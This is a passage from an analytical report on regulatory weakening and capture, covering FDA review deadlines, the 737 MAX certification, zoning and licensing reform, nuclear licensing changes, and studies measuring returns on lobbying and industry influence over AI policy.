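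Even if the pattern is real, deadlines may not cause it. The FDA probably approves easy cases early, which leaves the difficult drugs for near the deadline, and difficult drugs may be riskier whenever they are approved.

Studies of the whole program are more reassuring. The congressional audit office found that safety problems led to the withdrawal of 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began and 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after. Grabowski and Wang (2008) found no link between faster reviews and serious adverse reactions. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the program saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. They calculated the first figure by converting economic gains into years of life rather than by following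 patients, and the second leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the 1992 law did more good than harm.

Both sides could be right. Hiring more reviewers may have saved many lives, and the rush before each deadline may have caused some deaths. If so, the remedy would be to keep the fees and allow more time for difficult drugs.

### Capture, or too few staff?

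All three agencies relied on companies for information, but the FDA relied least on their judgment. Drug companies run their own trials, and FDA reviewers then reanalyze the data. For many requirements, the FAA let Boeing's employees decide whether Boeing had complied, while the Minerals Management Service wrote dozens of the oil industry's technical standards into its rules.

Money created a different problem at each agency. Oil royalties gave the Minerals Management Service a reason to want more drilling. The FDA collects drug companies' fees whether or not it approves their drugs, but it can't easily afford to lose those fees, so the industry has some influence over its deadlines. The FAA benefited from delegating reviews to Boeing, which paid for reviewers that Congress would otherwise have had to fund.

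Overload is a simpler explanation for the FAA's failure than regulatory capture, which the House committee blamed. In an audit, the inspector general found that engineers in the office overseeing Boeing struggled to balance certification with oversight. An Interior Department board reported in 2010 that the Minerals Management Service had about one inspector for every 54 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, compared with one for every five on the Pacific coast.

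An overloaded agency makes mistakes because it doesn't know about a danger, while a captured agency may side with a company even after its own experts have warned of one. MCAS mostly looks like overload and poor communication. Other FAA decisions look more like capture. Managers overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favor on rudder cable protection for the 737 MAX and lightning protection for the 787. Managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule specialists, so these two cases don't settle whether the FAA was captured.

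Evidence supports both explanations offshore as well. The Interior Department's inspector general reported in 2010 that some inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from companies they oversaw. That was serious misconduct, but it doesn't explain why the agency excluded ordinary exploration plans across much of the Gulf from detailed review.

Neither explanation fits the FDA's deadlines well. The agency had more reviewers than before, and conscientious officials can make worse decisions when rushed, even if they favor no one.

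More money would help an overloaded agency, but it would do little where managers overrule the specialists they already have. An industry can also help create the overload by opposing a bigger budget for its regulator. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the 2018 aviation law is the best candidate for corrosive capture, because it moved control toward the industry and the industry reportedly lobbied for it. Corrosive capture is harder to prove in the other cases.

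### Warnings that came before the failures

The FAA received warnings about its oversight for years before it approved the 737 MAX. In November 2011 the inspector general reported that some FAA offices were not effectively tracking or dealing with company representatives who performed badly. In 2015 the inspector general said that the FAA had no comprehensive way to decide how many overseers it needed, and that its oversight often turned up minor faults such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the approval, unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent. They predicted that audits after certification would be unlikely to catch unsafe features.

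Some of the best evidence was not public at the time:

| Warning sign | Example | Who could see it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The company takes over more of the checks | Boeing's share rose from 28 of 87 tasks to 79 of 91 | The FAA and Boeing |
| Reviewers feel pressure | 39 percent of the Boeing representatives who answered a 2016 survey reported "undue pressure" | Boeing, until a whistleblower gave the survey to Congress |
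| Oversight finds mostly trivial faults | The FAA's paperwork errors | Anyone who read the 2015 audit |
| An old exemption covers a new danger | An exclusion from the 1980s applied to very deep wells | Anyone who compared the rule with the drilling |
| Decisions bunch up before a deadline | Drug approvals after 1992 | Anyone with the application and approval dates |

These signs are easier to recognize after a disaster. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, although four manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. Someone who called the system dangerous in 2011 would have seemed wrong for seven years. Many agencies are short of staff, and most don't have a disaster soon afterwards, so the signs are more useful for choosing which agencies to audit than for predicting accidents.

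A state air agency could publish similar figures for data center permits, such as the number of applications per engineer, the share of projects that use general permits or exemptions, and the size of the largest project in each of those categories. Federal environmental reviews now have deadlines too, so agencies could report how many they finish in the last week before the deadline. A sharp rise in any of these figures would be a good reason to have independent engineers recheck a sample of recent approvals, though it wouldn't prove that scrutiny had weakened.

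## Rules that lasted or were rebuilt

Savings banks, derivatives and the 737 MAX are well-known cases of rules failing. Zoning and occupational licensing, by contrast, have survived decades of complaints about their economic costs. Nuclear licensing also changed little for decades, but it has been changing quickly since 2024.

### Zoning

Zoning lets a local government decide what owners may build on each piece of land. Strict limits in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area keep out workers who could earn more there. Hsieh and Moretti estimated in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (2019) that such limits lowered American economic growth by 36 percent between 1964 and 2009. In their model, loosening the rules in three cities would raise national output by 3.7 percent, or about $1.1 trillion a year in today's economy.

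Later checks found errors in these estimates. In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan noticed that the paper's annual effects were too large to fit its total over 45 years, and Hsieh and Moretti confirmed the mistakes, according to Econlib. Greaney (2026), in a comment also titled *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, found errors in their code. With those errors corrected, the model implied that looser rules would reduce output, a result hardly anyone believes.

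The deeper problem was a choice of units. Lecture slides by Takahashi (2025), *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, set out the equation for the price of housing in a city,

P = c × L^γ,

where c is a constant, L is the number of workers and γ is higher where it is harder to build. Loosening the rules lowers γ. But the model measures L as a share of all workers, which is always less than one, and a number below one gets bigger when γ falls. For a city with 4 percent of workers, cutting γ from 1 to 0.5 raises L^γ from 0.04 to 0.2, so looser rules would make housing five times as expensive. If L is instead a count of 4 million workers, the same change makes housing 2,000 times cheaper.

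Greaney fixed this by comparing each city's population with its 1970 level, which gives the same ratio in any unit. The estimated gain from looser rules then fell to about a hundredth of the original figure. Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023) reported it as 0.02 percent of output, or about $6 billion a year. In a referee report reprinted in Bet On It's *Hsieh Replies to Greaney*, Hsieh rejected the critique and argued that it ignored economy-wide effects. He did not address the coding errors in that reply, and the journal that published the original paper also published Greaney's comment.

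*Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications* (Duranton and Puga, 2023) finds a larger gain with a different model, in which people become more productive by working near one another. In this model, loosening the rules in seven big cities would raise national output by 7.95 percent but consumption by only 2.16 percent, because bigger cities also bring longer commutes and more expensive housing. Even that may be too high because, as Market Urbanism points out, the next 20 million people to move to New York would include fewer investment bankers willing to work 70-hour weeks.

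The national cost of zoning is uncertain, but the private gain from getting around it is substantial. In each of those seven cities, a house at the edge of town sells for at least $200,000 more than it would cost to replace, including the land. Permission to build 1,000 more houses could therefore be worth up to about $200 million, and most of the limits are still in place.

Duranton and Puga's explanation is that existing residents set the limits, and the people who would like to move in can't vote there. As a city becomes more productive, more people want to come, and residents have more to lose from crowding. American data fit the model's prediction that larger, more productive cities have stricter rules. Economic pressure on zoning can therefore make it stricter. Yoder (2020), in *Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics?*, matched property records in California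 and Texas with comments at city council meetings and found large inequalities in which residents speak.

A state can take the decision away from local residents. Legislatures considered 412 housing reform bills in 2025 and passed 124 housing laws, according to the American Planning Association's *What We've Seen on the Housing Front 2025*. Most of these laws did not change the core of zoning. The association's *State Limits on Local Zoning* reports that 18 states limit local control over small second homes on a lot, but only eight limit zoning that allows just single-family houses. California and Vermont come close to banning such zoning, but even they guarantee only duplexes. Wyoming instead gives builders a permit for certain homes automatically if officials take more than 30 days, the National Law Review reports.

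States have helped data centers less than they have helped housing. By July 2026, only West Virginia had overridden local zoning for large data centers, while Florida had passed a law to protect local zoning.

### Occupational licensing

In the 1950s, about 5 percent of American workers had jobs that required a license, according to the Pioneer Institute. By 2025, 21.6 percent of employed people held one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was 71 percent among healthcare practitioners and 6 percent in computer and mathematical jobs.

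*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) studied occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers valued the work of licensed people more highly, but the extra value offset only 80 percent of the price increase. Higher wages made up for only 60 percent of what the required training cost workers. Overall, licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and customers got from an occupation by 12 percent, and workers bore 70 percent of that loss.

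Kleiner has also written that licensing brings "little improvement to service quality, health, and safety", in a passage quoted by the Mackinac Center, a think tank that wants fewer licenses. Customers may be paying partly for reassurance. But the Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License* notes that the study reveals little about medicine and law, which every state licenses. The study is therefore a good argument against licensing florists but not surgeons.

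Even if licensing is a bad deal for workers, those who have already paid for training have a reason to defend it. Suppose training costs a barber $20,000 and higher wages will return $12,000 of that. The barber would have been better off if the state had never required a license, but repealing the requirement after the barber has trained would take away the $12,000 without refunding any of the training cost.

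In *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, Thornton and Timmons (2015) looked for every case where a state had stopped licensing an occupation. They found eight in 40 years, and in four of them people soon tried to bring the license back. Several of the occupations were tiny. Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers when it dropped their license, and Virginia had four licensed naturopaths. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013.

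About 36 states passed laws requiring periodic reviews of whether licenses were still needed, but about half later repealed or suspended them. Reviewers usually recommended keeping the license. When they didn't, legislatures usually ignored them, as Hawaii's did at least three times over barbers and beauty workers. License fees also bring in money that states don't want to lose. In Indiana, the sponsor of a bill to stop licensing six occupations withdrew it after a week.

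Exemptions were easier to win than full repeal. Many states required people who braid hair to hold a cosmetology license, which could take 2,000 hours of training, though most cosmetology schools don't teach braiding. After a federal judge ruled against Utah's requirement in 2012, the state exempted braiders and kept the license for other cosmetologists. Several other states made similar exemptions. Reform has picked up a little since then, and Michigan has dropped a handful of licenses, but full repeal is still unusual.

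### Nuclear licensing

Until 2026, a company that wanted to build an American nuclear reactor had to apply under rules from 1956 or 1989. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* criticizes the 1989 process for producing only two working reactors in nearly 40 years. Licensing wasn't the only obstacle, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also licensed reactors that utilities abandoned or never started as construction costs rose and natural gas became cheap. Electricity demand barely grew from the late 2000s until recently, so few companies had much reason to push for looser nuclear rules. The long survival of these rules is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to pressure than the survival of zoning.

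The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which had support from both parties in Congress, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to complete public licensing hearings within two years of accepting an application, according to Nuclear Engineering International. President Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025 went much further. It gave the agency nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and 18 months to finish it, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The new regulations must include fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, including 18 months for a new reactor.

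Power for AI was one stated reason for the order, but not the main one. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) opens with dependence on foreign technology, regulatory barriers and support for the domestic nuclear industry. The order mentions AI, alongside quantum computing, as an industry that nuclear plants could supply. A companion order signed the same day dealt more directly with reactors for AI data centers. But Congress had ordered a new licensing framework in 2019, before the AI boom, and the ADVANCE Act's full name refers to clean energy. AI probably made an existing campaign to change nuclear licensing more urgent and gave it richer supporters.

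In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed the framework that Congress had ordered, almost two years early. Officials expect it to cut reviews to 18 months or less. A rule that loosened the procedure for mandatory hearings took effect in May (NRC, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026). In July the agency proposed a much broader, 553-page overhaul (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). An executive order had set a November 23 deadline for finishing all the rules, and officials said in March that they were on target (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026).

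Some of the changes seem only to save time, since NRC engineers learn little from requiring the same test twice. Under an October rule, a company can support its application with test results from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already tried out. The company must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

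A November rule is harder to judge. The NRC is narrowing the reviews done by the independent expert committee that has long advised it on reactor safety. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that these reviews will be limited to safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The committee's chairman supports the change, and the experts may well do better work with fewer routine cases. But the change gives companies a reason to describe new features as familiar ones, as Boeing's employees did with MCAS for much the same reason.

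### Rebuilding after harm

The best-known example of a disaster strengthening a rule is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Under a 1938 law, an American company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't object in time, and had to show only that the drug was safe. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more evidence. In late 1961, reports from Germany linked the drug to the birth defects.

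Few of the affected children were American, largely because of Kelsey. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill had been greatly weakened before newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, but Congress passed a strong version by October. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, and the FDA's failure to respond no longer counted as approval.

Other rules came back only after much greater harm at home, and some then weakened again. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that looser rules and softer supervision had contributed. Stricter rules might not have saved the bank, because its managers had also made a bad bet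 on interest rates.

The aircraft certification law of December 2020 repealed the 2018 provisions and added new requirements. The FAA had to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf at companies like Boeing, and manufacturers had to disclose more about systems like MCAS. The law gave manufacturers two years to finish certifying aircraft that lacked modern cockpit alerts. Two new versions of the 737 MAX missed that deadline, and Congress exempted them in exchange for other safety improvements.

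Colorado waited the longest to bring back licensing for funeral directors, which it ended in 1981. Its own reviewers repeatedly advised against restoring it because they saw no evidence that a licensing board would improve oversight. In 2023, investigators found 190 bodies at a funeral home in Penrose. The governor signed new rules in May 2024, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Several funeral industry regulation bills signed into law* (2024). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-173* (2024) requires funeral directors to have licenses from January 2027.

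| Rule | Weakened | Harm | Repair | Weakening to harm | Harm to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings banks | 1982 | 1986 | 1989 | 4 years | 3 years |
| Derivatives | 2000 | 2008 | 2010 | 8 years | 2 years |
| Midsize banks | 2018 | 2023 | No new law | 5 years | – |
| Aircraft certification | 2005 | 2018 | 2020 | 13 years | 2 years |
| Offshore drilling | 1980s | 2010 | 2010 | 20–30 years | Under 1 year |
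| Colorado funeral directors | 1981 | 2023 | 2024 | 42 years | 1 year |

The starting years are debatable, since the FAA had delegated some work for decades before 2005. The Interior Department, not Congress, repaired drilling oversight by breaking up the Minerals Management Service and tightening safety rules. Thalidomide isn't in the table because nobody had weakened the drug law beforehand.

When a weakened rule was repaired, the repair took three years or less, but the harm had taken four to 42 years to appear. Earlier detection would therefore have prevented more harm than faster legislation. The table also leaves out any weakened rule whose harm nobody has noticed.

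### When repair works

Thalidomide's effects were easy to see because the birth defects were unusual. Air pollution's effects are harder to see because it mostly adds to deaths from common diseases. Suppose a town of 100,000 people normally has 900 deaths a year, and a gas turbine causes ten more each year. Chance alone moves the yearly total up or down by about 30, the square root of 900. Over n years the turbine adds 10n deaths, while the random variation grows to about 30√n. It would take 36 years for the extra deaths to reach twice the random variation, a common threshold for taking a result seriously.

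Researchers who combined records from 36 similar towns could find the same effect in one year. Detecting such harm therefore depends on someone collecting the records and having the money to analyze them. An agency that has lost its scientists may not learn that its weaker permits are causing deaths.

People must also be able to trace the harm to its cause. Flight recorders helped investigators connect two crashes to one piece of software within months. Experts still disagree about how much derivatives contributed to the 2008 crisis, but Congress regulated them anyway. Rules can therefore be rebuilt without agreement on the cause, though the disagreement probably makes a later rollback easier to defend.

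Finally, there must be people left who are able to make the repair. Society survived every disaster in the table, though many people died. A pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI might be too large to recover from. A less extreme problem is that, by the time the harm appears, the industry may be so important to jobs or government revenue that no politician dares to restrict it.

### Do smaller accidents come first?

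Optimists reply that small accidents usually come before big ones and give people time to act. Thalidomide fits this fairly well for the United States, which fixed its law after a disaster that mostly happened elsewhere. So does the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It released little radiation and caused no clearly established deaths, but the NRC responded with stricter operator training and better emergency planning.

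How much protection this gives depends on whether people act on the warnings. Suppose small accidents happen k times as often as disasters, and each one leads to a repair with probability q. If accidents are independent, the chance that a disaster comes before any repair is

1/(1 + kq).

With ten small accidents for each disaster, the chance is 9 percent if every small accident leads to a repair, 17 percent if half do, and 50 percent if only one in ten does.

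The 737 MAX is an example of a low q. The Lion Air aircraft narrowly escaped crashing, but it flew again the next day and crashed. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second plane crashed in March 2019.

Small accidents are also less useful as warnings when many people are exposed to the same flaw at once. Badly built bridges usually fail one at a time, so engineers can inspect the others after the first failure. But a company can release a new AI model to millions of users on the same day, so a serious flaw may do widespread harm before anyone has investigated the first case.

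## Studies that measure business influence on rules

Economists and political scientists have tried to measure business influence more systematically, because well-known cases of deregulation can't show how often lobbying works. Their estimates of firms' return on a dollar of lobbying range from just over $2 to $220, and the highest estimate is the least reliable.

### What a dollar of lobbying buys

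The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 gave multinational companies one year to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Companies had to disclose how much they brought home, so researchers could work out what each one saved. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated that firms that lobbied for this tax holiday saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. According to a newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009), 93 large firms spent a total of $283 million on lobbying and saved more than $62 billion.

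This calculation credits lobbying with the whole saving, which assumes the tax holiday had no chance of passing without it. If lobbying raised the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, it was worth $6.2 billion to the 93 firms, or $22 for each dollar they spent on lobbying. Firms that hadn't lobbied could also use the low rate. In all, 843 firms brought home $312 billion, according to *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009).

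The tax holiday study also covers only one lobbying campaign, which succeeded. It leaves out firms that lobby for a tax break, don't get it and earn nothing from the effort. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009) reports Mazza's own caution that nobody knows whether the return was typical.

Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to improve on the estimate. Firms with more money abroad had more tax to save and more reason to lobby, so savings and lobbying would rise together even if lobbying did nothing. To account for this, they used the conservatism of each firm's main ally in Congress, the member who had received the most money from the firm over the years. They argued that a firm with a conservative ally needed less lobbying to win support for a tax cut, and that the ally's views wouldn't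 otherwise affect how much the firm brought home.

By this method, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million of tax savings for the median firm. That is roughly a seventh of the earlier figure, and Chen and colleagues designed their method to give an upper bound. Even so, the law offered every firm the same rate, so it is hard to see how one firm's extra $1 million could have raised its own savings by $32 million. The method may not have fully accounted for other differences between firms.

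Lobbyists were also lucky that a trade ruling had pushed Congress to repeal an export subsidy, which left about $50 billion for other tax breaks.

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) covers proposals that failed as well as those that became law. Kang identified 538 energy policies in 445 bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008, excluding spending bills. Only 45 of the policies became law. Kang tracked policies rather than bills because a policy can fail in one bill and pass in another. For example, a tax credit for solar power failed with an energy bill and then passed as part of the 2008 bank bailout.

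Kang sorted 42 major firms and trade associations into four groups (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and modeled lobbying as a contest between them. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by only 0.05 percentage points. The groups still earned an average return of 137 to 152 percent because the policies were worth so much to them. The average policy was worth $802 million to the coal group, which spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. A change of only about 0.09 percentage points in a policy's chance of passing was enough to give the group its estimated return of 146 percent.

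These figures depend heavily on Kang's model. Firms report their total lobbying spending but not how much went to each policy, so Kang had to infer those amounts. The study also covers only one industry in one Congress, and it leaves out lobbying that keeps a proposal from being introduced.

A study of a single, much more prominent bill, the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, found a larger effect. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Ashwin Rode and a colleague used a prediction market, where people bet on whether such a law would pass, to estimate how much each firm stood to gain or lose. They concluded that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points and earned firms an average return of more than 400 percent.

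| Study | Subject | Return on $1 of lobbying | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | 2004 tax holiday | $220 saved | Credits lobbying with the whole tax break |
| Chen and colleagues | 2004 tax holiday | $32 saved | Every firm could use the same rate, however much it lobbied |
| Rode | 2009 climate bill | More than $4 | One unusually prominent bill |
| Kang | 538 energy policies | About $1.40 after costs | Infers spending on each policy from a model |

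### Why firms don't spend more

*Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) argues that campaign contributions mostly don't buy policy, which would explain why firms don't give much more. After accounting for differences between legislators and between constituents, the paper found little relationship between contributions and legislators' votes. Most of the money came from individuals, who gave more as their incomes rose, just as people spend more on other things they enjoy. The paper also found that contributions had not grown appreciably as a share of national output in more than 100 years.

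In a follow-up, *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda (2004) looked for the returns in stock prices. They wrote that, "being good liberal Democrats", they had expected to find that corporate donors benefited substantially, but investors did not seem to believe that donors did.

Lobbying, as distinct from campaign giving, may well be profitable for firms. *Lobbying and Taxes* reports that, among all American firms with public accounts, those that spend more on lobbying pay lower tax rates the next year, although the cost to the government appears modest.

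Kang's estimates suggest that firms might still spend little on lobbying because the returns fall quickly after the first dollars. Suppose a proposal worth $800 million to a firm has no chance of passing without lobbying, and nobody else is lobbying. Spending $66,000 in support raises its chance by 0.017 percentage points, which is worth $136,000. Raising the budget to $3 million costs $2.9 million more but adds only another 0.033 points, worth $264,000, so a sensible firm would stop long before that.

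Firms can therefore earn a high average return on lobbying while spending little on it. Total spending is also a poor guide to influence, since an industry that doubles its lobbying may get very little more. Kang suggests that returns may instead be high because only some firms have the access and organization to lobby effectively, so they face few competitors.

### Most campaigns fail to change policy

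In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues studied a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying the federal government, to avoid relying on famous cases. They interviewed the main advocates and followed each issue for four years. Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure, so knowing which side was richer was little help in predicting the winner.

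In Kang's summary of the findings, defenders of existing policy had several advantages. Politicians and the public can pay attention to only a few proposals at once. A challenger has to get past every veto point. Defenders can always point out that nobody knows what a change will do. In an earlier paper on the same issues, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that supporters of the status quo had to lobby much less than challengers.

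Other research also suggests that blocking a policy change is easier than securing one. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that firms that expected to lose from the Waxman-Markey bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. In Kang's model, spending $3 million against a policy that was otherwise certain to pass lowers its chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points, 24 times the effect of spending the same amount in favor of one that otherwise had no chance. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.2-point estimate includes zero, and Kang notes that the difference may disappear with a different equation in the model.

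Rich groups may have influence even though the link between money and outcomes is weak. Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, counted 214 sides across the 98 issues, or about two per issue, and both sides of an issue may have wealthy members. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that total spending on the two sides cancels out, while the positions of a few top groups affect which policies pass.

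Money also helps determine which issues people lobby on. The Cato Institute's review notes the book's finding that the problems of the poor are missing from the agenda of Congress. A random sample of lobbied issues can't include a rule that nobody could afford to lobby for. And an existing policy that survives attempts to change it may be the result of earlier lobbying.

Four years is also short compared with how long a rule can last. If a rule has a 60 percent chance of surviving each four-year campaign against it, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 22 percent chance of surviving three in a row.

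AI firms are on both sides of this divide. A developer that wants easier air permits has to change existing policy, which puts it at a disadvantage, while a company that wants to prevent a new license for AI models is defending existing policy. Baumgartner and colleagues found a modest link between resources and success among defenders, so AI firms' money may help them more in stopping new rules than in removing old ones.

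### Comments on proposed rules

Agencies write many of the rules on permits. Before deciding on a rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. Early studies of this process found little evidence that business had more influence than others, a finding that Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee challenged in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues summarize their research and related work as showing that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

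Comparing comments with final rules can't show whether an agency was already planning the change business wanted. Tran and colleagues also report that studies using software to compare large numbers of comments with rules find weak associations at best.

Agencies may also mention business comments without following them. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record that would hold up in court.

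Tran and colleagues studied what commenters tell the government about AI. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. After dropping duplicates and comments under two pages, most of which came from individuals, they had 2,664. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited.

Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments to regulators than most other organizations did, despite reason to expect them to submit a lot of technical evidence. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at about three times the businesses' rate,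 so firms may leave the legal argument to them.

About 42 percent of research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Self-citation was also common, but 38 organizations accounted for more than half of it, and only 10 of those were businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone provide little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through superior information. That seems right about citations, but they are an imperfect measure of information. A turbine manufacturer can send an agency emissions figures from its own tests without citing anything, and officials may find those figures more useful than ten research papers. AI tools that write comments could make citations an even poorer measure by making them very easy to add. The study also can't show what regulators did with the evidence, because many of the proposals and requests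 have not led to a rule.

### Evidence of attempts and evidence of success

Researchers who study capture in AI policy have relied mainly on interviews and news reports. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

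| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs or computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favorable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and executives | 7 |
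| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, so the experts' main concern was corrosive capture rather than the barriers to entry that Stigler emphasized.

Yet most of the experts did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces an outcome against the public interest, and the experts named 14 different goals that regulation should serve. The 15 interviews that mentioned agenda-setting therefore show that informed people see companies trying to set the agenda, but they don't show that any company succeeded.

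Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common argument against regulation, which appeared in 16 of the articles, was that it stifles innovation.

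A company can use many of the mechanisms without changing any rule. For example, "playing victim" means complaining in public about unfair rules, and a complaint counts as an instance whether or not it leads to an exemption.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3 percent of the 75 they sampled from the news agency Reuters. It was also often hard to decide which mechanisms an article showed. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

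Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, but they urge the public to treat it as an emergency. The count of 249 does not justify treating it as one, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

Calculating how often companies succeed in weakening rules requires a full list of their attempts, including failures that got little attention. News coverage can make the rate look too high or too low. Suppose companies try to weaken 200 rules and succeed with 20, a success rate of 10 percent. If reporters cover 10 of the successes and 18 of the failures, the rate will appear to be 36 percent. But if companies succeed mostly where nobody is watching, reporters might cover 2 of the successes and 90 of the failures, and the rate will appear to be 2 percent.

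Interviews also give an incomplete picture of companies' attempts to influence rules, because experts remember some attempts better than others and never hear of many. Even a full list would not be enough to measure influence, because a researcher would still have to estimate what officials would have done without the pressure. Interviews and news reports are more useful for identifying the methods companies use, so that researchers can test whether they work.

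### How large the influence is, and where it is largest

Lobbying money seems to have little influence on a typical proposal in Congress. Kang estimates that spending $3 million in support of a hopeless bill would raise its chances of passing by about 0.05 percentage points. For a developer that would otherwise lose $5.5 billion to delay, that increase would be worth only $2.75 million. All the lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill moved its chances by perhaps 12 points.

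Lobbying that only slightly changes a bill's odds of passing can still do a lot of harm. Big Think reports that the lobbying on the Waxman-Markey climate bill had an estimated social cost of $60 billion, because the bill was so important. Firms also have good reason to keep lobbying when changing the odds by a tenth of a percentage point pays for itself.

Influence is probably greatest on technical issues that few people notice. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than the officials and can produce more of the statistics. Voters are also unlikely to punish a politician over a definition they have never heard of. The EPA's proposal to redefine when construction begins is this sort of issue, unlike a repeal of the Clean Air Act, which would get wide news coverage.

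The evidence for this view is mostly indirect, however. In these studies, lobbying changed a bill's chances most on a famous climate bill, although lobbyists there had the advantage of defending existing policy. A lack of organized opponents also does not seem to be enough to make lobbying powerful. In Kang's data, competing energy groups canceled only 20 percent of one another's direct effects, so lobbying would have had little influence even without opposition.

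None of these studies measures how often a company gets the decision it wants on a single permit or a minor exemption, where the odds may be much better than for a bill. To measure this, researchers would need a random sample of such decisions and a record of what the agency intended to do before the company contacted it.

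## Permits for data centers and their power supply

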